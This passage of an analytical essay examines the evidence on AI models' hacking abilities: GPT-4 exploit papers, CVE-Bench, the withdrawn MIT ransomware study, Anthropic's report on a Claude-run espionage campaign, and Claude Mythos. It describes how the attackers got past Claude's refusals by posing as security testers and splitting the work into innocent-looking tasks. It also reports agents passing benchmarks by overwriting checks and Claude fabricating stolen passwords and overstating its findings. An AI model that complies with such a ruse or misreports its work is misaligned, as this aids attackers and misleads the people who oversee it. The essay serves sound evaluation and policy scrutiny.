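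Their own cybersecurity example was the automated search for software flaws. They judged that open models added little risk at the time, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They also knew of no case of a criminal succeeding with an open model. They didn't assume that closed models were much safer. The company running a closed model can watch its users, but a request to find a flaw in code may come from a thief or from the person who wrote the code.

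Kapoor and colleagues stated that their low rating assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The rating also depended partly on the lack of known criminal successes, though criminals seldom publish their results. It was reasonable for February 2024 but could soon become outdated.

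The method can also show that open models add considerable risk, as Kapoor and colleagues found when they applied the same six questions to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Non-experts could make such images much more easily with the models than with Photoshop, and people had already been harmed. But the method doesn't include a way to weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of.

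In July 2025, the 17 researchers and three others published a fuller position, this time declaring several company ties. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited inconclusive studies to delay regulation. They still wanted policy to focus on marginal risk, but also wanted governments to help produce the evidence. They recommended encouraging tests before a model's release, protecting outside researchers from legal threats, and publishing who paid for a test and how much time and access the testers had. They also favoured "if-then" plans, in which people who disagree about the future agree now on what to do if particular evidence appears.

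The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept limited evidence as grounds for mild measures but want better evidence for severe ones. They differ mainly over which measures count as mild and who should bear the burden while the evidence is missing.

### What each approach would ask of a hacking paper

Most of the 15 measures apply to AI developers, not academics, but the same reasoning can be applied to academic papers. A hacking paper would need only enough evidence to justify a closer look. The February 2024 paper meets that standard because it showed GPT-4 hacking 11 practice websites. That is a decent reason to make OpenAI test its models for hacking and report the results, but not to ban anything. Casper and colleagues also want developers to publish redacted versions of their documents and give the authorities access to the full versions. A university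 could do the same with its prompts and logs.

The six questions are more demanding. To answer them in the April paper, Fang and colleagues would have had to describe a particular attacker, such as a small criminal gang with no programmer, and estimate how much damage such gangs already do with public exploits. They would then have had to compare a gang that has GPT-4 with one that has only Metasploit and a search engine, and consider whether defenders could use the same agent to find their own unpatched machines first. The published paper deals mainly with the fourth question, and only in part.

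The July 2025 proposals would add an agreement made before the experiment. For instance, the researchers and OpenAI might have agreed that if an agent with no descriptions and no web access could exploit a third of the flaws, OpenAI would limit who could use the model for such work. GPT-4 exploited one flaw in 15 without descriptions, so OpenAI would not have had to limit access, but everyone would have known what later result should worry them.

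### When a precaution pays

Some arithmetic shows why early warnings can be worthwhile even when they are probably wrong. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A national health agency that reads a paper about AI hacking might consider ordering hospitals to replace an old booking program. The replacement would cost $1 million. If the danger is real, attacks would cost the hospitals $20 million, and the replacement would prevent $10 million of that. The order therefore saves money on average if the probability that the danger is real is above 10 per cent, so the agency can be right to act on the paper even if it thinks the paper is probably wrong.

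Now suppose that a second danger of the same size will appear next year, and that this one is certain to be real. Obeying a second order would cost the hospitals $1 million and save them $10 million, a net gain of $9 million. There is normally a 90 per cent chance that they will obey, but this falls to 50 per cent if the first order was a false alarm. A false alarm therefore costs a further 40 per cent of $9 million, or $3.6 million. The first order is now worth giving only if 10*p* is greater than 1 + 3.6(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 34 per cent.

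The agency could also have told the hospitals that the danger was uncertain. The hospitals would then feel less cheated by a false alarm, and the chance that they obey next time might fall by only 5 percentage points. That drop would cost $0.45 million, and the first order would be worth giving if *p* were above 14 per cent.

| Effect of a false alarm on the next order | Cost of the lost trust | Precaution pays when *p* is above |
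|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% |
| Large, because the agency claimed certainty | $3.6 million | 34% |
| Small, because the agency admitted doubt | $0.45 million | 14% |

If the real probability is 20 per cent, the frank order gains $0.64 million on average and the exaggerated one loses $1.88 million. The frank order would gain less but still do better than the exaggerated one even if admitting doubt made hospitals half as likely to obey it.

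Nobody has measured how much one mistaken warning about AI reduces trust in the next, so the real thresholds could be quite different. But they rise with the amount of trust lost.

### Whether this excuses an exaggerated paper

None of the reasons for warning early requires a researcher to exaggerate. An accurate paper can reach defenders as soon as an exaggerated one. Fang and colleagues could have cut the sentence about "the first examples of concrete harm" from the conclusion of their February paper without delaying it. The experiments that Rohlf wanted would have taken only a little longer. Repeating all 75 attempts with the descriptions but without web access would have cost $264 in OpenAI fees, at the April paper's average of $3.52 a run.

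Careful work may well get less attention, and a defender of the papers might say it gets ignored. But attention helps only if people learn the right lesson from it, and some reporters in 2024 told readers that no patches existed.

Researchers can still warn about things nobody has observed, as long as they present the warning as a prediction. Casper and colleagues quote a history of the ozone debate, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted people to check. The February 2024 paper made a similar prediction about open-weight models, since anyone could test it later.

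A company can also take precautions without claiming to be certain. In February 2026 OpenAI classed its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber capability, its first model to get that rating, because it passed the thresholds on three sets of hacking tests. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had this capability, and that passing the tests was necessary but not sufficient for it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyber attacks, but it still added monitoring and limited advanced functions to trusted users.

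The case for early warnings supports doing and publishing research before anyone has proved the danger, but it does not support claims that go beyond the evidence. It also counts against Rohlf's confidence that the narrative was false, because missing data could not show that.

### CVE-Bench

Kang's group addressed several of Rohlf's complaints in March 2025 with *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025). They assembled 40 critical-severity flaws in web applications, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. For each, they built a sandbox containing the vulnerable program and reproduced a working exploit to prove that an attack was possible. This took 5 to 24 hours per flaw. They released the code and data, and running the whole test cost less than $100.

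An agent passes if it achieves any of eight goals, such as crashing the website, reading a secret table in its database or logging in as the administrator. Software checks the result.

Zhu and colleagues tried three agents running GPT-4o, with five attempts at each flaw. The best score without descriptions was 13 per cent. The paper gives two figures for the best score with descriptions, 13 per cent in the introduction and 25 per cent in the results. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original scores as 10 per cent without descriptions and 12.5 per cent with them. This is the same sort of carelessness as in 2024, but anyone can now check the scores by running the test again.

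One of the three was the team of agents from the June 2024 paper. It had scored 53 per cent on the group's own small set of flaws, but here it scored at most 13 per cent without descriptions, even with a newer model and sqlmap. The two tests differ in several ways, but the gap is a reason not to treat either score as GPT-4's general success rate.

The team also relied on sqlmap in a logged attack on a billing system. After sqlmap found the weak point, the supervising agent told its SQL specialist to write an attack without it, and 12 attempts failed. The team then went back to sqlmap, which copied out the whole database. Database access made up 68 per cent of the team's successes without descriptions, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to sqlmap. They reported no scores for sqlmap on its own, so Rohlf's original question remains unanswered.

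The low scores did not last. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent on 34 of the 40 flaws, without descriptions of them or access to the programs' source code. That rate was for a single attempt, not the best of five. OpenAI's own experts considered the flaws fairly straightforward, and the test covers only web applications. Even so, a government reassured by the 2025 scores would have been badly out of date within a year. This is good evidence for early warnings, and it came from a test that others could repeat.

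### A checklist for tests

In July 2025 Kang's group and researchers from several other institutions, including Kapoor, who had helped write the six questions, published a checklist for tests of AI agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two main conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the skill the test is supposed to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grading software records a success only when the agent has really succeeded.

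Many well-known tests of AI agents have flaws that distort their scores. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38 per cent of the airline tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed. The correct response was to leave the booking alone, so an agent that did nothing passed all of them. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the hidden checks and score 100 per cent without doing any of the work. Flaws can also lower scores. In another test, 13 of 46 browser tasks stopped working after the websites they used had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

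Zhu and colleagues found similar flaws in CVE-Bench. In one form of SQL injection, the attacker tells the database to pause if a guess is correct, and learns the answer from the delay. The grading software looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request, even if the database never carried it out. This flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. A second flaw, which added 10 points, let agents pass by directly contacting a server they were supposed to trick the website into contacting.

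The scores published in March 2025 were too low to include an error of 32.5 points, so that figure must come from a different version, a different agent or only some of the tasks. According to *CyberEvolver*, the corrections went into version 2.0. OpenAI used version 1.0 to get its score of 90 per cent, so lenient grading may have raised that score. But even after subtracting both errors in full, the score is about 47 per cent, far above any score from March 2025.

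Under the checklist, researchers should also release the data and the testing software, keep agents away from the answers, report statistical significance and compare the results with suitable baselines. The April 2024 paper would do badly by these standards because its agent had web access, its logs were not published and its comparison with existing tools was uneven.

A test can follow the checklist and still be narrow. *CWE-bench* (2026) describes a test of how well agents find and repair flaws across 185 types of weakness. Different agents led on different classes of weakness, so a test limited to a few classes could have ranked them differently. A poor result may also mean that the testers used the model badly. In its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound, because better prompting or longer runs might draw out more capability.

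### Sharing evidence without sharing the attack

Even with better tests, reports can contain details that could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, offers a workable arrangement. The developer leaves these details out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. A follow-up study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared the standard with three developers' reports from spring 2025, partly to learn which requirements developers would find hard to meet.

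The same arrangement would work for hacking. Fang and colleagues could have given their prompts and logs to Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2023. Its staff could have rerun the agent, checked whether it opened any public exploits, and published the answer without revealing OpenAI's secret. Outsiders would still have had to trust the institute, but a named institute that describes what it checked is easier to hold to account than the anonymous officials Brito and Watkins complained about.

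Researchers can also reduce the problem by testing agents on flaws that are already public, as CVE-Bench does. If the flaw is new, they can publish a *hash* of the exploit, a short string of characters computed from the exploit file. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the exploit. After the vendor has released a patch, the researchers publish the exploit, and anyone can check that it produces the same hash. This proves that they had the file when they published the hash, but until they publish the exploit, readers have to trust that it works.

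All of this assumes that outsiders can test the models. Many companies' terms of service forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, so researchers who test those safeguards properly may lose their accounts or face legal action. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for good-faith testing. Security researchers in the United States already have some such protection when they look for flaws in ordinary software.

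## Two contested reports of AI-run attacks in 2025

A laboratory test can show what a model is able to do, but not whether criminals and spies are using it. Two reports in 2025 claimed to show such use. In April, researchers from MIT and a security company reported that AI was behind four out of five ransomware attacks. In November, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. Security researchers objected to both reports, and MIT withdrew the first.

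### How an attack counted as AI-driven

*Ransomware* is software that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) attributed 80.83 per cent of 2,811 recorded ransomware incidents to gangs that used AI. Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker belong to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre in MIT's business school. Their two co-authors worked for Safe Security, which sells AI software for managing cyber risk.

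Siegel and colleagues counted 2,272 of 2,811 attacks as AI-driven, but they classified the gangs, not the individual attacks. Once they had labelled a gang as an AI user, they counted all of its attacks as AI-driven. The total could therefore include attacks in which AI played only a minor part or none at all.

They gave no definition of AI use and no test for it, but they did cite a source beside the name of each of the eight gangs they counted:

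| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about one attack |
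| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on the gang's use of AI |

The advisories come from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and are the sources for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three quarters. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, noted that none of the advisories mentions AI. A prediction about 2025 is not evidence of what Akira did in 2024. Judging by the titles, only the FunkSec source was about a gang already using AI, and FunkSec carried out less than 3 per cent of the 2,811 attacks. Siegel and colleagues cited a few more sources for a longer list of 29 hacking groups, but did not say which source supported which entry.

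The total of 2,811 is just as odd. A later table in the paper lists the "top 10" ransomware gangs associated with AI, adding Play (340 attacks in 2024) and Medusa (199) to the eight above. The ten gangs' attacks for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811, so the total seems to leave out every other gang. That would make 80.83 per cent the eight gangs' share of attacks by these ten, not of all ransomware attacks. Since the table describes Play and Medusa as AI-associated too, the paper's own labels would put the figure at 100 per cent. The table also lists 117 attacks in 2023 by RansomHub, a gang that first appeared in February 2024.

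### The objections

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks ransomware gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He complained mainly that it gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major gang used AI. For instance, Siegel and colleagues wrote that the gang REvil used AI to set its ransom demands. Beaumont replied that CISA had never said so and that REvil was operating before generative AI became popular. The paper also said that Emotet, a malicious program whose network the authorities had dismantled years earlier, had AI-like features.

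Some examples Beaumont did not pick are worse. Siegel and colleagues described WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered because the programs spread by themselves, which computer worms have done since the 1980s. They also wrote that LockBit's software used AI models to choose when to lock a victim's files, often at night or on a weekend, though a timer could do that.

Marcus Hutchins, famous for stopping WannaCry, said he burst out laughing at the title and "laughed even harder" at the methodology, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He also thought such work damaged public understanding of ransomware.

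Beaumont also made the stronger claim that he had "never seen an 'AI ransomware' incident ever", and several professional investigators agreed. Their experience is good evidence that the gangs were mostly getting in by old methods such as stolen passwords, and Gooding found the same pattern in the 2025 reports from Verizon and from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Their experience is weaker evidence that the gangs never used AI, because a criminal who asks a chatbot to polish a *phishing* email, which tricks someone into giving up a password, leaves little for an investigator to find. Some of the 2,811 attacks probably involved AI, but nobody knows how many.

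The critics also suspected a conflict of interest. The paper's cover listed each author's employer, including Safe Security, but the paper left out other ties to the company. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. Gooding added that companies pay to join the MIT centre and that the paper cited Safe Security's own marketing. The paper ended by recommending AI for managing cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells. The authors should have disclosed the ties, but the table of gangs is enough to show what is wrong with the paper.

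### From working paper to statistic

Siegel and colleagues were the first to strengthen their own wording, and it became stronger still as others repeated it. They attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI" in the body of the paper, but wrote in the executive summary that AI "drives" 80 per cent of attacks.

MIT Sloan then promoted the paper in an article, and the press covered it. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) claimed that adversaries had used AI "80.8% of the time in their attacks", which treated a label for gangs as a finding about each attack. TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, implied that the remaining fifth was free of AI, although that fifth consisted of the gangs Play and Medusa.

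By 31 October 2025 MIT had taken the paper offline and posted a note that it was being updated after "some recent reviews". MIT Sloan also rewrote its article. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has no percentage and carries an editor's note about the change. TechRadar also reported the withdrawal, and Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* pointed out that the same reporter wrote both of TechRadar's stories. Expedient's *The AI Paradox* (2025), a cloud company's marketing page dated 6 November, still gave the 80 per cent figure.

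Siegel replied that the main points were that gangs were using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. This position is reasonable, but calling for a way to measure AI use is hard to reconcile with having already published a measurement to two decimal places.

No revised version appears to have come out since. The centre's bulletin for the last three months of 2025, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), mentions neither the withdrawal nor a new draft. No government appears to have used the figure in a policy document. It would have suited a government that wanted to control AI models poorly, because Siegel and colleagues did not ask for control. They listed regulation among the things that held defenders back and wanted companies to use more AI.

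Within a year, CBS News reported a similar number from a different report, in an October 2026 story headlined *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. "Linked" could mean that an AI agent ran the attack or that a gang member once used a chatbot, so readers first need to know whether anyone counted attacks or only gangs.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, described a single campaign, part of which the company had seen directly. Anthropic had detected the group behind it in mid-September, named it GTG-1002 and judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into "a handful" of them.

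The hackers first chose their targets and built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They connected it to ordinary hacking tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this sort of work, so the hackers told it they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. They also split each attack into small jobs that looked innocent on their own.

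Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The hackers approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for flaws to exploiting them, or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work and approving the attack. In a blog post with the same title as the report, Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six important human decisions.

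Anthropic's best-known claim was that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company also called the campaign the first documented case of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

### What the report documented

Anthropic runs Claude on its own computers, so it could see first-hand what the hackers asked for and what Claude did in response. It had little obvious reason to invent the user accounts it banned, and admitting that spies had fooled Claude was slightly embarrassing. The critics mostly did not dispute that somebody had used Claude for hacking.

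The rest of the report is harder to assess. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was involved, but published no evidence for this. It named no victims, which is normal in such cases, and did not explain how it had confirmed the successful intrusions.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure has the same problem. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of the requests to Claude, but did not explain how it arrived at the percentage or what it was a percentage of. In the report, the figure applies to "tactical" work, but in the blog post it applies to the whole campaign. It can't simply be Claude's share of working time in the report's examples, because the times given there put that share at about 95 to 97 per cent.

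The figure may also be too high. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what happened in Claude. If the hackers spent a week choosing targets, building their system or breaking into a network by hand, Anthropic's records would not include that work.

The speed of the requests is good evidence that the attacks were automated, but not that Claude acted independently. Anthropic wrote that the pace "proves the use of an autonomous model". That pace rules out a person typing every message, but an ordinary program can also send requests quickly. By Anthropic's own account, the hackers' software kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next, so some of what looked like Claude's independence may have been conventional programming.

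Anthropic also got the speed wrong at first. Its blog post described "thousands of requests per second", which was too high by a factor of perhaps a thousand. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", and marked the correction clearly at the foot of the page.

### Claude's false reports

Anthropic's report includes evidence that counts against its headline. According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The blog post described the problem more mildly, saying that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and only "occasionally" made such mistakes.

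This makes the report more believable, because a company that only wanted to frighten people could have left it out. But it also makes the division of labour harder to believe. Anthropic wrote that the hackers had to validate "all claimed results" carefully, which is difficult to do in the two to ten minutes that its example allows for human review. Perhaps the hackers checked the results elsewhere, but then Anthropic couldn't have counted that work.

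Anthropic's investigators contacted the victims and may well have confirmed the intrusions with them, but the report doesn't make this clear. How they checked also matters because Claude wrote the hackers' records of the attacks, and the investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

### The missing indicators of compromise

*Indicators of compromise* are technical traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or the hashes of their files. Security companies usually publish them so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same attackers. They also let outsiders check the report.

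Anthropic published none. The Stack collected the complaints. One security consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and a specialist who writes as djnn thought it "smells like bullshit". djnn pointed out that a reader could not learn from the report which tools the hackers had used, what they had taken, or how to spot an AI agent on a network.

Anthropic shared information privately with the authorities, industry partners and the organisations affected, so some defenders presumably knew more than the public. It may have had little to share about the hackers' files, since the hackers mostly used open-source tools that anyone can download. But it could have named those tools. Claude also confirmed its exploits by making victims' computers contact servers that the hackers controlled, and those servers' addresses would probably have appeared in Anthropic's logs.

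Other companies had published evidence for similar claims. On 8 October the security firm Volexity reported that another hacking group, believed to be linked to China, was using language models. Volexity published indicators of compromise and explained why it suspected AI. Among its reasons were the hackers' pace, the variety of their campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. The report makes it more likely that Chinese hackers were using AI in 2025, but it doesn't confirm that GTG-1002 did what Anthropic described.

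The critics had another reason for suspicion. In a 2024 blog post, Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, claimed that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with very little prompting. Sean Heelan, who later ran the QuickJS experiment, showed that in Clinton's example the model seemed to have made up both the bug and the fix. Clinton replied that he had been writing for "a broad, non-expert audience". The post doesn't discredit the later investigation, but it is a good reason to ask for the data.

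### The missing baseline

The report has the same gap as the 2024 papers. Anthropic did not compare the campaign with what a state hacking group could do using the same open-source tools without Claude. Such groups were breaking into technology companies and governments long before chatbots existed. Claude may have let this one attack more targets at once or use fewer staff, and either would increase the risk. But a handful of successes in about 30 attempts doesn't show that Claude did either without an estimate of how many the group would have achieved on its own.

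Anthropic also wrote that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale. This case is no evidence for that claim, because Anthropic described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The claim may still be true, and Anthropic hedged it honestly with "potentially".

### Murphy, LeCun and Sacks

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded publicly to Anthropic's report by calling for tougher regulation of AI. That is a much clearer link to a demand for control than any the 2024 papers have.

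Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain, for example by shutting out competitors. According to The Stack, LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

LeCun repeated Rohlf's charge and added a motive, that Anthropic hoped to have open models banned. He was right that outsiders could not verify the study, but he offered no evidence for the motive. The report does not mention open-weight models. In it, Anthropic asks AI companies to invest in safeguards and security teams to share information and try AI for defence.

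Someone who wants to limit open-weight models could still use the case as an argument, so LeCun's worry had some basis. Anthropic caught the hackers because they were using its own computers, and it could not have done so if they had downloaded an open-weight model. But that argument depends on what open-weight models could do in 2025, and the report contains no evidence about them. LeCun also worked for Meta, so he had the same interest in the question as Rohlf, although The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that he was reportedly about to leave.

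The Decoder's story also quoted David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, dates the remark to 14 October, a month before the hacking report came out, so Sacks was not talking about that report. According to 404 Media, he was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described AI as "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

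### The replies to the capture charge

Clark called Sacks's attack on Anthropic "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Gizmodo also quoted him as saying that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a single federal standard. Gizmodo wrote that Sacks's complaint rang hollow, though it did not consider AI companies above seeking regulatory capture. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the complaint "a convenient line" for people who wanted AI to advance faster.

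Anthropic's lobbying record contains evidence both for and against the charge that it seeks regulatory capture. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the only major AI lab to support SB 53, a California law requiring more transparency from the leading labs. A law that mainly burdens the leading labs is a poor way to keep small competitors out, and requiring disclosure is one of the milder forms of control. But Anthropic had opposed a federal bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. If every state wrote its own rules, a company with a large legal department would cope better than a start-up. Anthropic still faced the charge in August 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was too simple to treat all regulation either as capture or as protection for ordinary people, according to Fortune (2026).

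Anthropic also had a more ordinary commercial motive, since it sells AI and advised security teams to start using AI for defence. Siegel and colleagues gave much the same advice in a paper written with a company that sells AI for defence. These recommendations fit advertising better than they fit a campaign for regulation, and a company can advertise without any plan to influence Congress.

### How later accounts used the case

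On 17 December 2025 two subcommittees of the House of Representatives held a joint hearing on AI and cyber attacks, where the witnesses included Logan Graham of Anthropic. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training company SANS, Lee wrote that the hearing was about "something that actually happened". He described an attack on about 30 American targets, but Anthropic had written that the targets were spread across several countries.

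According to TechCentral.ie, the security company Malwarebytes wrote in its review of 2025 that the year had brought "the first confirmed cases of AI-orchestrated attacks". If it was counting GTG-1002, "confirmed" is too strong, because no victim, government or other security company appears to have published its own evidence about the campaign. Anthropic's testimony at a hearing doesn't corroborate the claim, since it comes from the same source, just as Vice President Cheney's television interview in 2002 added nothing to the leak about the aluminium tubes. Malwarebytes also wrote that attacks carried out by people "still dominated".

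Yoshua Bengio's panel was more careful in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026. It wrote that at least one real incident had involved semi-autonomous AI, with people intervening only at critical points, and that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. It was also unsure whether AI had made cyber attacks more frequent or more severe overall. "Semi-autonomous" fairly describes what Anthropic reported, and is better than Anthropic's own phrase about an attack largely without human intervention. But the panel counted the incident as real on the company's word, and a government official who read only the panel's sentence about it would not learn that the details came from the maker of the AI.

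### A wrong claim and an uncheckable one

Siegel and colleagues published enough for outsiders to show that they were wrong. Anyone could look up the advisories they cited or add up the column of attacks, and MIT withdrew the paper within days of the criticism intensifying. Anthropic published almost nothing that outsiders could check, so nobody outside the company could have shown it if the 80 to 90 per cent figure was wrong. Its report may be entirely accurate, and models have improved so much since then that such a campaign no longer sounds remarkable.

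This gives companies a bad incentive to withhold their data, because publishing it exposes them to humiliating corrections as well as criticism. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by letting a government AI security institute check its logs. Until someone checks them, the report is a decent reason to require AI companies to watch for such misuse and report it. It doesn't do much to justify restricting open-weight models, which played no part in the attack it describes.

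In a later case, an investigator found signs of AI use without seeing the attacker's AI. Baciu's November 2026 report for the security company Bitdefender, *3AM Hits European Schools*, describes a ransomware attack on British schools in which some steps looked human and others looked like the work of an AI agent. After each of nine failed commands, the attacker tried again within 40 to 101 seconds. A complete rewrite took no longer than a tiny change, though a person would normally need more time for the rewrite. The attacker also tried to reach the schools' backup software with a connection number and login method that did not match the manual, a typical mistake for a language model working from memory.

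Baciu said Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine, so it could not tell which model was involved, or even whether a person had been copying commands to and from a chatbot. He thanked his colleague Martin Zugec for help with the research. A year earlier, during the row over the MIT paper, Zugec had complained about the security industry's "obsession with fictional threats".

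## Claude Mythos and the evidence of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. The 2024 papers dealt with practice websites and a few dozen known flaws. Anthropic now claimed thousands of unknown flaws in software that nearly everyone uses, and it withheld most of the details. But this time outsiders tested the model or checked its findings within weeks.

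### What Anthropic claimed and published

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) set out Anthropic's technical case on the day of the announcement. It reported that Mythos could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to hack, and the paper attributed the skill to general improvements in programming and reasoning. Engineers with no security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

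The researchers put each program and its source code in a container with no internet access, and gave Mythos a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. Mythos read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess. If the guess was right, it wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those that Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then read each report and discarded flaws that were real but trivial.

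This design avoids the main weakness of the April 2024 paper. An agent with no internet access can't look up an exploit, and there is nothing to look up if nobody knows about the flaw.

The best-known result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When data that OpenBSD sends goes missing, it keeps a list of the gaps and uses replies from the other computer to close them. An attacker can send a reply containing a number about two billion away from any sensible value. The arithmetic then overflows, and OpenBSD treats the number as both below the gap and above everything received so far. OpenBSD therefore deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashes.

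The search took about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

That flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it. A flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was worse. Mythos wrote an exploit for it that gave an attacker without a password complete control of a file server.

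Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Opus had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, and Firefox's developers had since fixed them. Opus turned those flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. In another test, each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software. The researchers graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 meant full control over what the program did next. Opus never got past 3, but Mythos reached 5 on ten fully patched programs.

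Most of the other evidence stayed private. Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues published hashes of documents about some of them and promised to reveal the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To show that the unpublished flaws were serious, they reported that hired experts had reviewed 198 of Mythos's reports and given exactly the same severity rating as Mythos in 89 per cent of them.

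### Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch page for the restricted release, eleven outside organisations would use Mythos to look for flaws in important software. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

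Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other developers, some of whom might be less careful, to have similar models soon. It also wanted time to build safeguards that would block dangerous requests. In October it opened a programme with three levels of access that security professionals could apply for. The programme included a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had worried less about Mythos's ability to find flaws than about its ability to turn them into exploits and join those exploits into a complete attack. Many of the critics tested only whether other models could find the flaws, so their results bear more on Anthropic's publicity than on its main reason for restricting the model.

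### False alarms

A model that finds real flaws is much less useful to an attacker or a defender if it also reports thousands that don't exist. In their April essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie accepted that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". The experts' agreement about 198 reports did not show how often Mythos flagged sound code before anyone filtered its output.

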